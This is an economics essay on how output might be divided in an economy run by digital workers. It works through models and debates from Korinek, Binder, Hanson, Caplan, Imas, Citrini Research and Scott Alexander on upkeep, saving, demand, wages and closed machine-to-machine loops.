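Humans need upkeep as well. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) models both humans and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve and multiply, and that supply work in return. Economists usually treat humans as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. As Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but the economic function is the same. He calls the machines artificially intelligent agents, and they don't have to be conscious to absorb resources.

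Everything the economy produces goes to one group or the other:

X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

X_h and X_m are what humans and machines absorb, L_h and L_m are their numbers, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. T is resources in fixed supply, such as land. Each group grows when its members absorb more than they need to subsist and shrinks when they absorb less.

In a later set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018), he calls the possible long-run combinations of humans and machines the absorption frontier. A simple case gives a feel for it. Suppose the economy has a fixed amount of land and produces

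Y = 100 × √(humans + machines)

Each human needs 1 unit of output a year to subsist. A machine does the same work but needs only a tenth of a unit.

| | Humans | Machines | Output | Share absorbed by machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| As many humans as possible | 27,778 | 222,222 | 50,000 | 44% |
| As many humans as at the start | 10,000 | 800,000 | 90,000 | 89% |
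| No humans | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100% |

The first machine adds half a unit of output and uses a tenth of a unit for upkeep, so it leaves more for humans. Each additional machine makes the land more crowded, and beyond 222,222 machines, another one adds less than it uses and begins to displace humans. If machines needed as much upkeep as humans, even the first would use more than it added, so machines would displace humans from the start.

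When there are as many humans as possible, machines receive only their upkeep, while humans receive their wages and all the income from land. Korinek points out that this could mean either that humans own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". The second reading describes Hanson's ems.

Machines could get a larger share by saving more patiently than humans and buying land, or by taking it. Output would keep rising as they did so. In the table, it doubles from the second row to the last, while the human population falls to zero.

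Korinek finds that as machines keep improving, human wages and the human population fall toward zero unless at least one of three conditions holds: humans keep all the property, machines have no use for the land and other scarce resources that human goods require, or machines need some good that only humans can help to make. His policy suggestions include guaranteeing every human a subsistence income and reserving some resources for humans.

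The model probably understates how well people would do, because it assumes that they multiply whenever they have more than they need, which rich societies stopped doing long ago. If the human population in the example stayed at 10,000 and its members owned everything, they would do best with 240,000 machines, and each person would get 2.6 times subsistence. Korinek's frontier also describes an economy that has stopped growing because it has used up its land or energy. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Epoch AI likewise expects land and energy to be the main limits in the long run, but thinks factories and equipment might be scarcer at first.

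### How many minds work in each factory

Binder's automated economy devotes little of its output to upkeep, unlike a society of ems working to keep themselves running. At maximum growth, data centers account for 0.5% of its output and robots for 1.4%. Building new data centers takes roughly another 1%.

One reason is that Binder's minds are cheap. Each server in *The AI Industrial Explosion* runs about 30 minds at human speed, which replace 130 people because they work around the clock. According to the post's appendix, renting such a server costs about $140,000 a year, or about $1,100 for each person it replaces, compared with the $70,000 a year that Binder allows for a human worker.

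The number of minds per factory matters even more. An input-output table assumes that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so a steel mill that used the work of 100 people would use the same amount of work however cheap it became. Its bill for mental labour would fall from $7 million to $110,000. In Hanson's 2001 model, firms use more minds as minds get cheaper, and they keep spending the same share of their income on labour. The steel mill would still spend $7 million, but it would employ about 6,400 minds instead of 100 people.

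The digital workers could redesign the mill's furnaces, inspect every batch and negotiate every delivery. But the last few thousand would each have to be worth $1,100 a year to a mill that used to run with a hundred people. Hanson expects something like this in *Variations*, where falling computing costs lead workplaces to use more minds and fewer tools of other kinds.

The record of computers so far supports Binder. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of business income going to information technology has fallen since 2000, even though computing has become far cheaper. If extra digital workers are as poor a substitute for furnaces and ore as computers have been, their upkeep will be a small part of output.

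Upkeep could still take a large share of output if digital minds turn out to be expensive. At about 65 times Binder's price, a digital worker would cost as much as a human, and its upkeep would take the same share of output as the wages it replaced. The amount of computing needed to do a brain's work is uncertain enough that the price could be this high. Hanson's answer might therefore fit the first years of digital labour, when minds are still expensive, better than the decades after.

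Even if every mind in Binder's economy earned a subsistence wage, exactly what it costs to run, upkeep would be only a percent or two of output. Peasants' food was most of what their society produced because that society had few machines and depended on their labour for almost everything. An economy full of automated factories could have equally poor workers and spend nearly all its output on other things.

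### Whether upkeep counts as output

Suppose an economy produces goods and services worth 100 a year, excluding ordinary inputs such as the steel in its servers. Keeping the digital workers running takes 70, new hardware for more workers takes 20, and humans consume 10. The amount of final output depends on what the workers are.

| | Workers count as persons | Workers count as equipment |
|---|---|---|
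| Upkeep of digital workers | 70 (final consumption) | 0 (intermediate input of 70) |
| New hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Human consumption | 10 | 10 |
| **Final output** | **100** | **30** |

If a government freed the workers and had their employers pay them 70 to buy their own electricity and cooling, final output would more than triple with no increase in electricity production.

We already treat the upkeep of people and machines differently. A driver's lunch is final consumption and the fuel in her truck is an intermediate input, although the delivery needs both. Korinek notes that one can view what his agents absorb as either consumption or investment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats digital workers as equipment, so firms buy computing from data centers the way they buy electricity.

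National accounts treat replacement hardware as investment. If 15 of the 70 went to replacing existing workers' worn-out servers, GDP in the right-hand column would therefore be 45, and only net output, which subtracts wear, would be 30.

The choice also affects measured growth. If upkeep doubled next year and everything else stayed the same, final output would rise by 70% when the workers are counted as persons but would not change when they are counted as equipment.

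High upkeep also leaves little for expansion. With 20 a year to spend on new hardware, the economy could double every month only if its stock of hardware, buildings and machines were worth about 2.4, or nine days of output. If the stock were worth three years of output, which is closer to today's economy, it would grow by less than 7% a year.

Hanson lists computers, energy, cooling and structures. For the economy to double monthly, most of the computers and structures would have to be for new ems, and they would be. After three years of monthly doubling, the original hardware would be a negligible part of the stock, so almost none of the production would replace old hardware. Hanson's answer is then very close to Woolsey's second guess, that ems would build computers and power plants to run more ems.

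### Who gets what is left

Caplan thinks the humans who own ems would get whatever the ems produce beyond their upkeep. In a July post, Caplan (2016) argued that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them, and humans would choose which brains to copy. He thinks that, apart from morality and law, employers' only reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. An em's owner could find out by making a few dozen copies and threatening them with death unless they excelled, then demand the same performance from every other copy.

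On Econlib (2016), Caplan added that workers' ability to quit has "massive distributional effects", because it forces employers to share what the workers produce. Docile ems would be even more profitable than frightened ones, since their owners wouldn't have to spend anything on frightening them. He doubts that ems would be conscious and regards this as a great outcome, with humans "fabulously rich and safe".

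In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour, and that they don't motivate the most productive people today. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's July post, pointed out that owners would also find it hard to supervise ems. If an em runs a thousand times faster than a human, an owner who checks on it daily does so only about once every three years of the em's life. These are good objections to rule by torture, but they apply less to docile ems, who would work hard without threats or close supervision.

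Hanson's better reply, which he gave to Gizmodo, is that slavery pays little when wages are near subsistence, and that high wages were what attracted slavers. In the lawyer example, owning all 10,000 lawyers brings in at most $20 million a year more than their upkeep if copying is free, while owning 2,000 brings in $84 million if copying is limited to that number. Owning minds therefore makes people rich mainly when something keeps others from copying more of them. Otherwise the money comes from owning the hardware, the land and the loans that ems have to repay, and Caplan's humans could be just as rich if the ems were free.

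Caplan's slogan for this future is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing populations to become richer, and Thomas Malthus, who expected them to stay poor. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan’s Case For Socialism* suggests that the outcome would instead be plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. That description is more accurate, because a human who owned nothing would have to compete with digital workers for wages that barely cover the cost of a computer. Hanson told Gizmodo that such people might or might not receive charity.

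## Output for human owners and buyers

Hanson writes little about the retired humans in *The Age of Em*, except that they live comfortably, far from the em cities, on their investments in the em economy. Caplan thinks this understates their position. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he compares them to hypothetical foragers and subsistence farmers who own 90% of the industrial world's housing and financial assets. Even if they never ran a company, they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge".

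Human owners would need to save much more of their gains to stay in charge than to stay wealthy. Suppose a retiree has $10,000 invested in an economy that doubles every month, and her investments keep pace. She could spend $10,000 every month and still have her original $10,000, so even modest savings would support her. But her share of the economy would halve every month, falling to 1/4,096 of its original size after a year. If she instead spent only a tenth of her gains, starting with $1,000 in the first month, she would still have more than half of her original share after a year, and would by then be spending $2.2 million a month.

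Human owners also have to keep their property. Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the risk would be about 40% every human year. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" for the year or two that the age of em lasts, and could say little about what came after.

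### How much owners would reinvest

Economists often use the Ramsey rule to work out how an owner should divide income between consumption and saving:

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the return on investment and g is the growth rate of consumption. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less the owner cares about next year than about this year, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

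An owner who saves a dollar today gets it back next year with the return r. But she is impatient, and by next year she will be richer, so each dollar will be worth less to her. She should keep saving until the return just makes up for her impatience (ρ) and the lower value of a dollar to her (ηg), which happens when r = ρ + ηg.

In Binder's automated economy, r is the von Neumann growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, with factories running day and night, growth falls from 0.59 a year to 0.32 once owners consume as the rule recommends, so output doubles in about 2.2 years instead of 1.2. Setting ρ to about 0.1 and η to about 1.5 reproduces this result and the other three in Binder's summary, allowing for rounding.

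Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists that Binder cites, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. The choice matters a lot:

| η (with r = 0.59 and ρ = 0.1) | Growth per year | Share of net output reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 83% | 17 months |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 55% | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.25 | 42% | 34 months |

A discount rate of 10% is high for this kind of calculation. Binder considers a large ρ because the period might be dangerous, and people save less if they might not live to enjoy the proceeds. Caplan's 40% risk of expropriation would act like a discount rate of about 50%. In an economy that could grow by 59% a year, the rule would give growth of only about 5% a year, because owners would rather consume now than build machines they expect to lose. In an economy that could double every month, the same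 risk would lengthen the doubling time by only about three days.

Owners who reinvest part of their output consume less for only a short time. If they reinvest half, so that output doubles every 20 months, Binder points out that the goods and services people receive also double every 20 months. After the first doubling, half the output equals the whole output at the start. So within 20 months, these owners consume as much as they would have if they had never reinvested anything, and from then on they consume more.

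Saving matters even less in the first few years, while the economy is still short of machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, energy output takes 2.4 years to double if owners reinvest all they can, 2.6 years if they reinvest half and 3.8 years if they reinvest 30%. These figures exclude construction delays. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't shorten the doubling time, because the industries that build machinery can't expand any faster.

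Owners might save more than the rule recommends because they compete. Binder gives the example of two equally large countries that can both grow by 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the second's output after two years.

### Who would buy it all

A reader of Binder's series objected that everything we make today ends up with a human who wants it, so as long as humans stay in control, the economy can't grow faster than their wants. If it doubles every month, the reader asked, "who is buying a car every other day?"

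If the economy kept making the same things for the same people, someone who now buys a car every ten years would eventually have to buy one every other day, or about 1,800 times as many. That takes eleven doublings, which would last eleven months if output doubled monthly, eleven years if it doubled yearly, and 18 years if it doubled every 20 months. The objection is therefore a serious problem for Hanson's economy within its first year, but for Binder's only after about a decade.

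The Ramsey rule doesn't resolve the objection, because it assumes that people never get enough. With an η of 1.5, an extra dollar loses about two thirds of its value each time consumption doubles, but its value never reaches zero. An owner a thousand times richer than today therefore still invests for tiny improvements, though she would have no reason to if she had everything she wanted. Binder's growth rate of 0.32 therefore depends on wants fading gradually without ever stopping.

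The history of lighting is a good test of how demand for a good levels off as its price falls. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, takes the example from Luis Garicano. Lighting a home took a day's wages in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. Imas points out that people don't use 40,000 times as much light, since a room can be bright enough. But a reader of the essay looked up the increase and put it at about 13,000-fold per person. If that is right, people found uses for far more light, though their spending on it fell to about a third of what it had been.

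People also start to want things that didn't exist before. Imas lists air conditioning, international travel, cosmetic surgery and video games, and suggests that rich owners might next spend their money on AI companions, virtual reality and longer lives. The car question is misleading here because owners can take extra output as new goods instead of more cars. But inventing new goods and enjoying them both take time, so this argument is much stronger if output doubles yearly than if it doubles monthly.

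Much of the demand for things that already exist is also unmet. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting goods that automation would newly make affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. If owners reinvested half of all output, the total would have to reach 20 times today's level before people received ten times today's output. With output doubling every 20 months, this would take a little over seven years. Adding the slow start gives roughly the decade that Binder expects.

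However, most people with unmet wants are poor. A farmer in Malawi may want a house, a car and a refrigerator, but robot factories will make them for her only if she or somebody else pays. Poverty is so widespread that the world could use ten times as much output, but the factories' owners could have all they want long before output grows that much.

### Fish, coconuts and missing buyers

Imas describes an island where this happens. A hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. The workers spend all their wages on fish and coconuts. Each owner consumes ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

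First, somebody invents nets that fish by themselves. The workers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper and everyone may be better off. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers now earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most machines stand idle. If each worker used to eat five fish and five coconuts a day, the island's output falls from 1,200 units a day to 200.

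Martin Ford and Jaron Lanier made similar arguments in earlier books. Imas finds the intuition strong enough to deserve a proper model, in which firms produce only what people buy:

Y = B / (1 − m)

B is baseline spending, which doesn't depend on income, and m is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents, so m falls when income moves from workers to owners. Cheaper goods raise B, but only a little, because people have limited wants. The first two rows of this table are Imas's example, and the others change one assumption each:

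| | Workers' share of income | Baseline spending | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 38 | 100 |
| After automation | 5% | 40 | 52 |
| Cheap and new goods double baseline spending | 5% | 76 | 99 |
| Dividends replace the lost wages | 60% | 40 | 105 |

Output nearly halves in the second row, although the economy could produce far more than before. The size of this fall depends heavily on satiation. If cheaper and newer goods led people to double their baseline spending, as in the third row, output would hardly fall even though workers had lost almost all their income.

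The model in the table also leaves out investment, so owners don't spend the money they save. In reality they might use it to build machines, and orders for machines add to demand just as orders for fish do. Imas therefore adds investment, which starts at 15% of output. Investment would have to rise to more than half of output to keep output at 100 after automation, which Imas considers unrealistic unless profitable investments become much more common. Interest rates would have to fall to encourage so much investment, and if they can't fall far enough, output drops to about 37.

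But the owners in Binder's economy reinvest more than half of net output when η is 1.5, because a machine there pays for itself in under two years. Firms would want to borrow at returns that high even if interest rates were far above today's, so a floor on interest rates wouldn't matter. Imas's trap requires automation that makes workers unnecessary without making investment very profitable. That could happen if digital minds replaced office workers but robots still worked poorly, since there would be less use for new factories.

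High returns still depend on somebody wanting the eventual output. Owners on the island who never expected to want more wouldn't build more nets, however productive the nets were, unless they valued a bigger stock of machines for some other reason, which the next section covers. Investment can make up for weak demand for consumption today as long as owners expect to want more later.

Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy, though weak demand could slow growth. For the economy to shrink, wages would have to collapse almost completely, the rich would have to run out of things they want, their savings would have to lie idle, and governments would have to do nothing. Any one of these might happen, but Imas doubts that all four would happen together.

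### Too little saving

Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the economy shrinks for nearly the opposite reason. People work when young, some of them writing software, and live on their savings when old. When software starts to last longer, programmers earn more at first, but new code gradually becomes less valuable as old code accumulates. Programmers then move to other work, where they push down wages. Young people then earn less and save less, so the economy ends up with fewer machines.

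In one simulation, better software first raises national income by 7.8% and then lowers it to 4.2% below where it started. Wages fall by 25% and the stock of machines and buildings by 65%. If people save much more of their wages, better software leaves them permanently better off.

This is a poor description of an economy whose owners reinvest their profits. In the model, old people use up their savings, so each generation must rebuild capital from its wages. Families and companies that keep their machines and reinvest the income don't need wages to build capital. Each period in the model also lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments a long time to notice that capital is shrinking.

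### Ghost GDP

The idea of missing buyers reached a much larger audience in February 2026 through Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). The piece, based on an idea by the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, is written as an investment memo from June 2028. It introduced the phrase "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Its preface describes it as a scenario, not a prediction.

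In the scenario, AI improves and companies lay off office workers. The companies spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The former employees spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and cut costs by buying still more AI. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and American share prices have fallen by 38%. Labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

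Brady (2026) summed up the worry as AI being "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities dismissed the essay as ignorant of basic macroeconomics.

In one of the memo's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its workers have lost $30 million, but the AI suppliers have gained $15 million and the company has $15 million more to pay its owners, invest or pass on to customers through lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who receive this $30 million leave some of it unspent. Their spending and investment would therefore act as a brake on the feedback loop, which Citrini Research writes has no natural brake.

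Owners might not spend all of their income. In Imas's simple model without investment, a fall in labour's share from 56% to 46% lowers output by about 15% unless baseline spending changes. Baseline spending would have to rise by 17% to prevent this. Such a drop is plausible as a recession if layoffs come quickly, banks have lent heavily to the people who lose their jobs, and new factories take years to plan, but it's much less plausible as a permanent state.

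The phrase "ghost GDP" is also misleading. If GDP rises while households buy less, investment, government purchases or exports must have risen. In the memo, much of the money goes into data centers. This output has a buyer, even if the workers who lost their jobs get nothing from it.

### Higher productivity, lower production

Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, describes another way for automation to shrink output, even without satiated owners. In the paper's model, one firm is the only employer and seller. Workers own no part of it and won't work for less than a certain wage. The economy has a fixed stock of 50 units of capital.

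At first, the firm produces 100 and pays roughly 45 in wages. Then it gets a technology that uses capital without any workers. Once a unit of capital can produce 1.2 units of output by itself, the firm moves all its capital to the new technology and dismisses all its workers. Output falls to 60, but the firm no longer pays wages, so it keeps all 60 instead of about 55. Output doesn't return to 100 until the technology has improved by another two thirds.

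Barkan attributes the fall mainly to the lack of competition, but with these numbers competing firms would dismiss their workers too. When capital can produce 1.2 units alone, diverting some of it to equip a worker raises output by slightly less than the minimum wage. The fall happens because workers and machines use the same fixed amount of capital and workers prefer to stay at home when wages are too low.

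The assumption most at odds with fast growth is that capital is fixed. If one unit of output could buy one unit of capital, the firm would need to spend 33 units, a little over half of what it still produces in one period, to get production back to 100. Barkan acknowledges that output grows without limit in models where capital grows, and that capital is roughly fixed only if technology changes much faster than firms can build. So the model could describe the first year or two after a sudden advance in AI, when output could fall while companies waited for new factories. Barkan notes that even a short fall might cause hunger or a financial crisis.

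### Spreading the income

Most of these problems are easier to solve if former workers own some of the machines. On Imas's island, giving everybody enough shares to afford ten fish and ten coconuts a day would raise output from 200 to 2,200. That would prevent the collapse, but output would still be below the 10,000 the machines could make, because people would already have as much as they wanted.

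Imas proposes a sovereign wealth fund, which would own part of the economy's capital and pay everyone a dividend. Alaska and the United Arab Emirates already have sovereign wealth funds. He prefers this to taxing AI companies, which could discourage investment. He also thinks people shouldn't be allowed to sell their stakes, because some would lose them to scams or emergencies and then have neither wages nor dividends.

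Such a fund could pay out much more as the economy grew. If it owned a tenth of a fully automated economy, where all income goes to owners, and reinvested half of what it earned, it could pay out only 5% of GDP while the economy was still its present size. Once the economy was 12 times as large, the fund could pay out 60% of today's GDP, about as much as all wages in Imas's example. Transfers would therefore be hardest to afford in the first few years, when people were losing their jobs and the factories hadn't yet been built.

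Citrini Research describes the American government's revenue as mostly a tax on human time. In its scenario, revenue from income and payroll taxes falls just as more people need help.

Imas expects political pressure to bring about transfers before the economy shrinks. Binder is less sure that the pressure would work. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens influence. A government that got its revenue from automated factories and its defense from drones could ignore them, as rulers with oil revenue often do. This seems a more serious danger than a shortage of demand, because an economy can keep growing while most people get little of its output. People should therefore probably get their shares early, while governments still need their work.

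### What people would still want from people

Owners who have enough fish might still pay people for services. If the ten owners on the island hired the hundred workers to sing, cook and teach, and paid each of them 20 units a day, the machines would again produce 2,200 units. The workers would not need shares, but their income would depend on what the owners chose to pay.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects much of the economy to move this way, into what he calls the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined it as goods and services that are valuable partly because a human took part in making them. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care, restaurants and crafts. Starbucks, for example, could automate most of its work, but it has been hiring more baristas per store after deciding that its earlier cuts were a mistake.

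Farming followed a similar pattern. About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900 and less than 2% are now, because machines made food cheap and people spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over three quarters of such shifts between industries, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. Judging by what the rich buy today, spending might next shift toward restaurant meals, entertainment and education. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio is higher for these categories.

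He also argues that some wants are hard to satisfy fully because they depend on what other people have. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. In another experiment, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, but a print made with AI only 21% more.

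This helps prevent a collapse in demand, but does much less to overcome a limit on growth. People's working hours can't double every year, and neither can the number of prints that nobody else owns. If owners spent more and more of their income on human services, Baumol's cost disease would set in, and prices would rise while the amount of services hardly grew. Money would keep circulating, but the robot factories would gain customers only as the people who worked for the owners spent their wages.

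Philip Trammell, commenting on Imas's essay, doubts that the relational sector will stay large. He points out that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-made luxuries since the Dark Ages. We are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet we spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors gave us other things to buy. Digital minds could invent new goods much faster, so the habits of today's billionaires may be a poor guide to what ordinary people will want once they are as rich.

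Imas's best response is that performers are a small part of the category, which also includes care, education, hospitality and similar services that employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But many customers of these services want the result more than the person. A patient might prefer a human nurse at the same price but choose a machine at a hundredth of the price. The experiments don't show how these customers would choose, because people bidding for a print are buying a luxury.

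Another reader objected that Imas assumes the gains from AI will reach most people. If only a few owners have money, they can hire only so many cooks and tutors, and a hundred million people looking for such work would have little power to bargain for good pay.

### Wages and other income

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI estimates about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years of early 2025, and about a two in three chance that they will within a hundred years. He means that a person's wages wouldn't buy enough food and other necessities.

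In the short run, wages depend on whether machines grow in number as fast as the digital workers. In the earlier formula, K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), wages halve if the number of workers rises eightfold while the number of machines stays the same. If machines also increase eightfold, wages don't change.

A fixed supply of land and energy lowers wages much more slowly. If their exponent in the formula is 0.05, each doubling of workers and machines reduces wages by about 3.4%, and ten doublings reduce them by 29%. Technology would have to improve by only about 3.5% per doubling to offset this, though wages would fall more if land became a bottleneck.

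Barnett accepts that better technology could raise wages for many years, but he expects this to end because technology can't improve forever. Even growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument about the very long run, but it supports his odds for the next century only if digital researchers use up most of the possible improvements within that time.

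Some economists answer that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. A person who is worse than a machine at every job can still do the job where the gap is smallest, and both sides gain from the trade. Barnett replies that the job this guarantees may not pay enough to live on. If a digital worker costs $1,100 a year, as Binder's figures imply, no employer will pay a human more than that for the same work. The exceptions are jobs where customers want a human. Barnett lists this preference and laws that protect human workers among the reasons wages might stay high.

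Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. Barnett is broadly optimistic about their living standards, because they could receive dividends, welfare payments and charity. He also warns that humans might eventually lose their property through expropriation or revolution. People who couldn't live on their wages would then have no other means of support.

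## Output reinvested in more machines, with no final consumer

If owners have all they want and nobody else has money, Imas expects firms to cut investment as well as production. This follows if people build machines only so that someone can eventually consume what they help produce. But machines could keep building more machines even if nobody ever consumed the output.

### Alexander's closed loop

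The best-known description of such an economy is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016). It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The batteries' inventor believes in technology, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The final consumer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

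The company then replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. An investment fund run by software buys the shares. Finally, the customers change too, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company changed in this way, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories, but Alexander thinks it would be "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

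Most of these steps save money because robots and software cost less than the people they replace, but losing human customers saves nobody any money. Graeme, the first reader to reply, similarly argued that you can replace the managers and the investors, but there are billions of consumers, and the owners of the first AIs would be exceptionally rich consumers.

Human customers could become unimportant without anyone deciding to get rid of them. Suppose households and trucking companies each buy half the batteries today, and only the trucking companies' purchases grow, by 20% a year. After twenty years, the trucking companies buy more than 97% of the batteries.

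Alexander also gives a simpler example, in which one company buys only steel and makes only mining robots, while another buys only those robots and makes only steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading and growing forever whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. He says he doesn't know whether a whole economy could form a loop like this, but adds, "you only need one".

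### The loop in numbers

Suppose a robot makes 14.4 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out. Building a new robot takes a year and 10 tonnes of steel. Steel costs $1,000 a tonne and a robot costs $12,000.

| | Steel company | Robot company |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at the start of the year | 100 robots for $1.2 million | 1,200 tonnes of steel for $1.2 million |
| Makes during the year | 1,440 tonnes of steel | 120 robots |
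| Sells its output for | $1.44 million | $1.44 million |
| Profit | $240,000, or 20% | $240,000, or 20% |

At the end of the year, each company spends all its earnings on the other's product. The steel company now has 120 robots and the robot company has 1,440 tonnes of steel, so both are 20% larger. They can repeat this every year without an outside customer.

Profit and growth are both 20%, and this would be true with other numbers as well. Profit is whatever is left after a company has replaced what it used up. If all of it goes into buying more inputs, the inputs grow in the same proportion. More generally,

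g = s × r

where g is the growth rate, r is the rate of profit and s is the share of profits that owners reinvest. When s is 1, the two rates are equal. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore also the rate of profit in an economy that reinvests everything.

If people own the two companies, they can take some of the profit out:

| Share of profit withdrawn | Owners receive in the first year | Growth | Size after ten years |
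|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20% | 6.2 times |
| Half | 10 robots and 120 tonnes of steel | 10% | 2.6 times |
| All | 20 robots and 240 tonnes of steel | 0% | Unchanged |

If the owners withdraw half the profit, they get $240,000 worth of robots and steel. If they trade these to a boatyard for a yacht, the loop has a final consumer.

Owners who withdraw nothing might only be postponing their own spending, but an owner who waits every year because there will be 20% more the next year never gets anything. Their companies are worth $2.4 million at the start and $14.9 million after ten years. If all the owners sold then, outside buyers would have to want about 620 robots and 7,400 tonnes of steel.

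If nobody owned the companies, the arithmetic would be the same. Software with instructions to reinvest everything would keep both companies growing at 20%.

It's harder to see how they would lose their owners. Alexander suggests that humans will always be the "stockholders of last resort" because people have to fund the first companies, though he asks whether this is right. It is right if owners sell only at a fair price, because the two companies have nothing except their robots and steel and would have to hand over all of it to buy out every shareholder. Ownerless companies could still result from gifts, theft or owners dying without heirs. Alexander's example is a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research.

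He expects such entities to have little influence, because they might hold 0.1% of the money while people held the rest. But he doesn't account for differences in saving. In an economy where capital can grow at 0.8 a year, if a fund started with 0.1% and reinvested everything while everyone else reinvested half, it would own half of all capital after about 17 years. A charity that spent its income on mathematicians would not increase its share in this way.

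### What could break the loop

This loop can run without customers as long as it makes all its own inputs. Suppose each robot also needs $1,000 of computer chips, from a company that accepts only money. The robot company must then sell a tonne of steel to outsiders for every robot it builds, and growth falls from 20% to 14%. If the chips for each robot cost $4,400, growth stops. If no outsiders want steel, the loop fails at any chip price because the company has no money to buy chips.

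An independent loop would therefore have to include every industry it needs. Binder's calculation suggests this is physically possible, because his model economy can grow at 0.59 a year when factories run day and night and households buy nothing. As far as machines and materials go, this seems to resolve Alexander's doubt about whether a full economy could form such a loop.

Alexander argues that the first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on. Nobody wants a closed loop with no final consumer, so one would form only by accident, if at all, perhaps because each layer of companies serves the one below it slightly badly. If 1% of the effort goes astray at every layer, only 37% of it still serves people after a hundred layers. He mentions a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London to let traders exploit tiny delays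 in communication.

Such drift would not be enough to close a loop, however. People at the bottom would be paying for a lot of wasted effort, and a competitor that wasted less could undercut the others. Alexander's example of an accidental loop is also much weaker than his example of steel and robots. Two pricing algorithms once pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million, but they didn't produce any more books.

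An ownerless loop would also attract people who wanted its property. After 50 years of growth at 20%, the two companies would hold about $22 billion of steel and robots, and a government could tax them or take them over. To last, the loop would need legal protection or its own weapons, so an accidental loop is even less likely than one that somebody builds and defends on purpose.

### Why anyone would keep reinvesting

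A reader asked who would buy a car every other day. In the comments on Binder's first post, another reader answered by imagining automated factories on an alien planet with some unimportant native creatures. The factories can double every month whether or not the creatures want their products.

The first reader replied that the question had assumed humans stay in control, and asked whether the people in charge of AI would just start building Dyson spheres, structures that would surround a star to collect its energy. The other reader answered that these people might have arms races or want to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion, and that either could use unlimited resources. The first accepted that this was possible, but thought it was a very specific scenario, like filling the solar system with statues of a great leader, and said it didn't look like the normal extension of today's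 economics.

The alien planet settles only what the factories could do. The question about cars was about why people would have them do it, and someone who forecasts monthly doubling for years on end does owe an answer. But rivalry is a much more ordinary motive than giant statues. In Binder's example of two countries that can both grow at 0.8 a year, the one that reinvests everything soon leaves the other, which reinvests half, far behind:

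| | Reinvests everything | Reinvests half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two years | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| After five years | 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Binder's figure of roughly double after two years is therefore correct, and the gap keeps widening. If the slower country copies the faster one, neither gets ahead or can safely stop, so both produce enormous amounts that nobody particularly wants.

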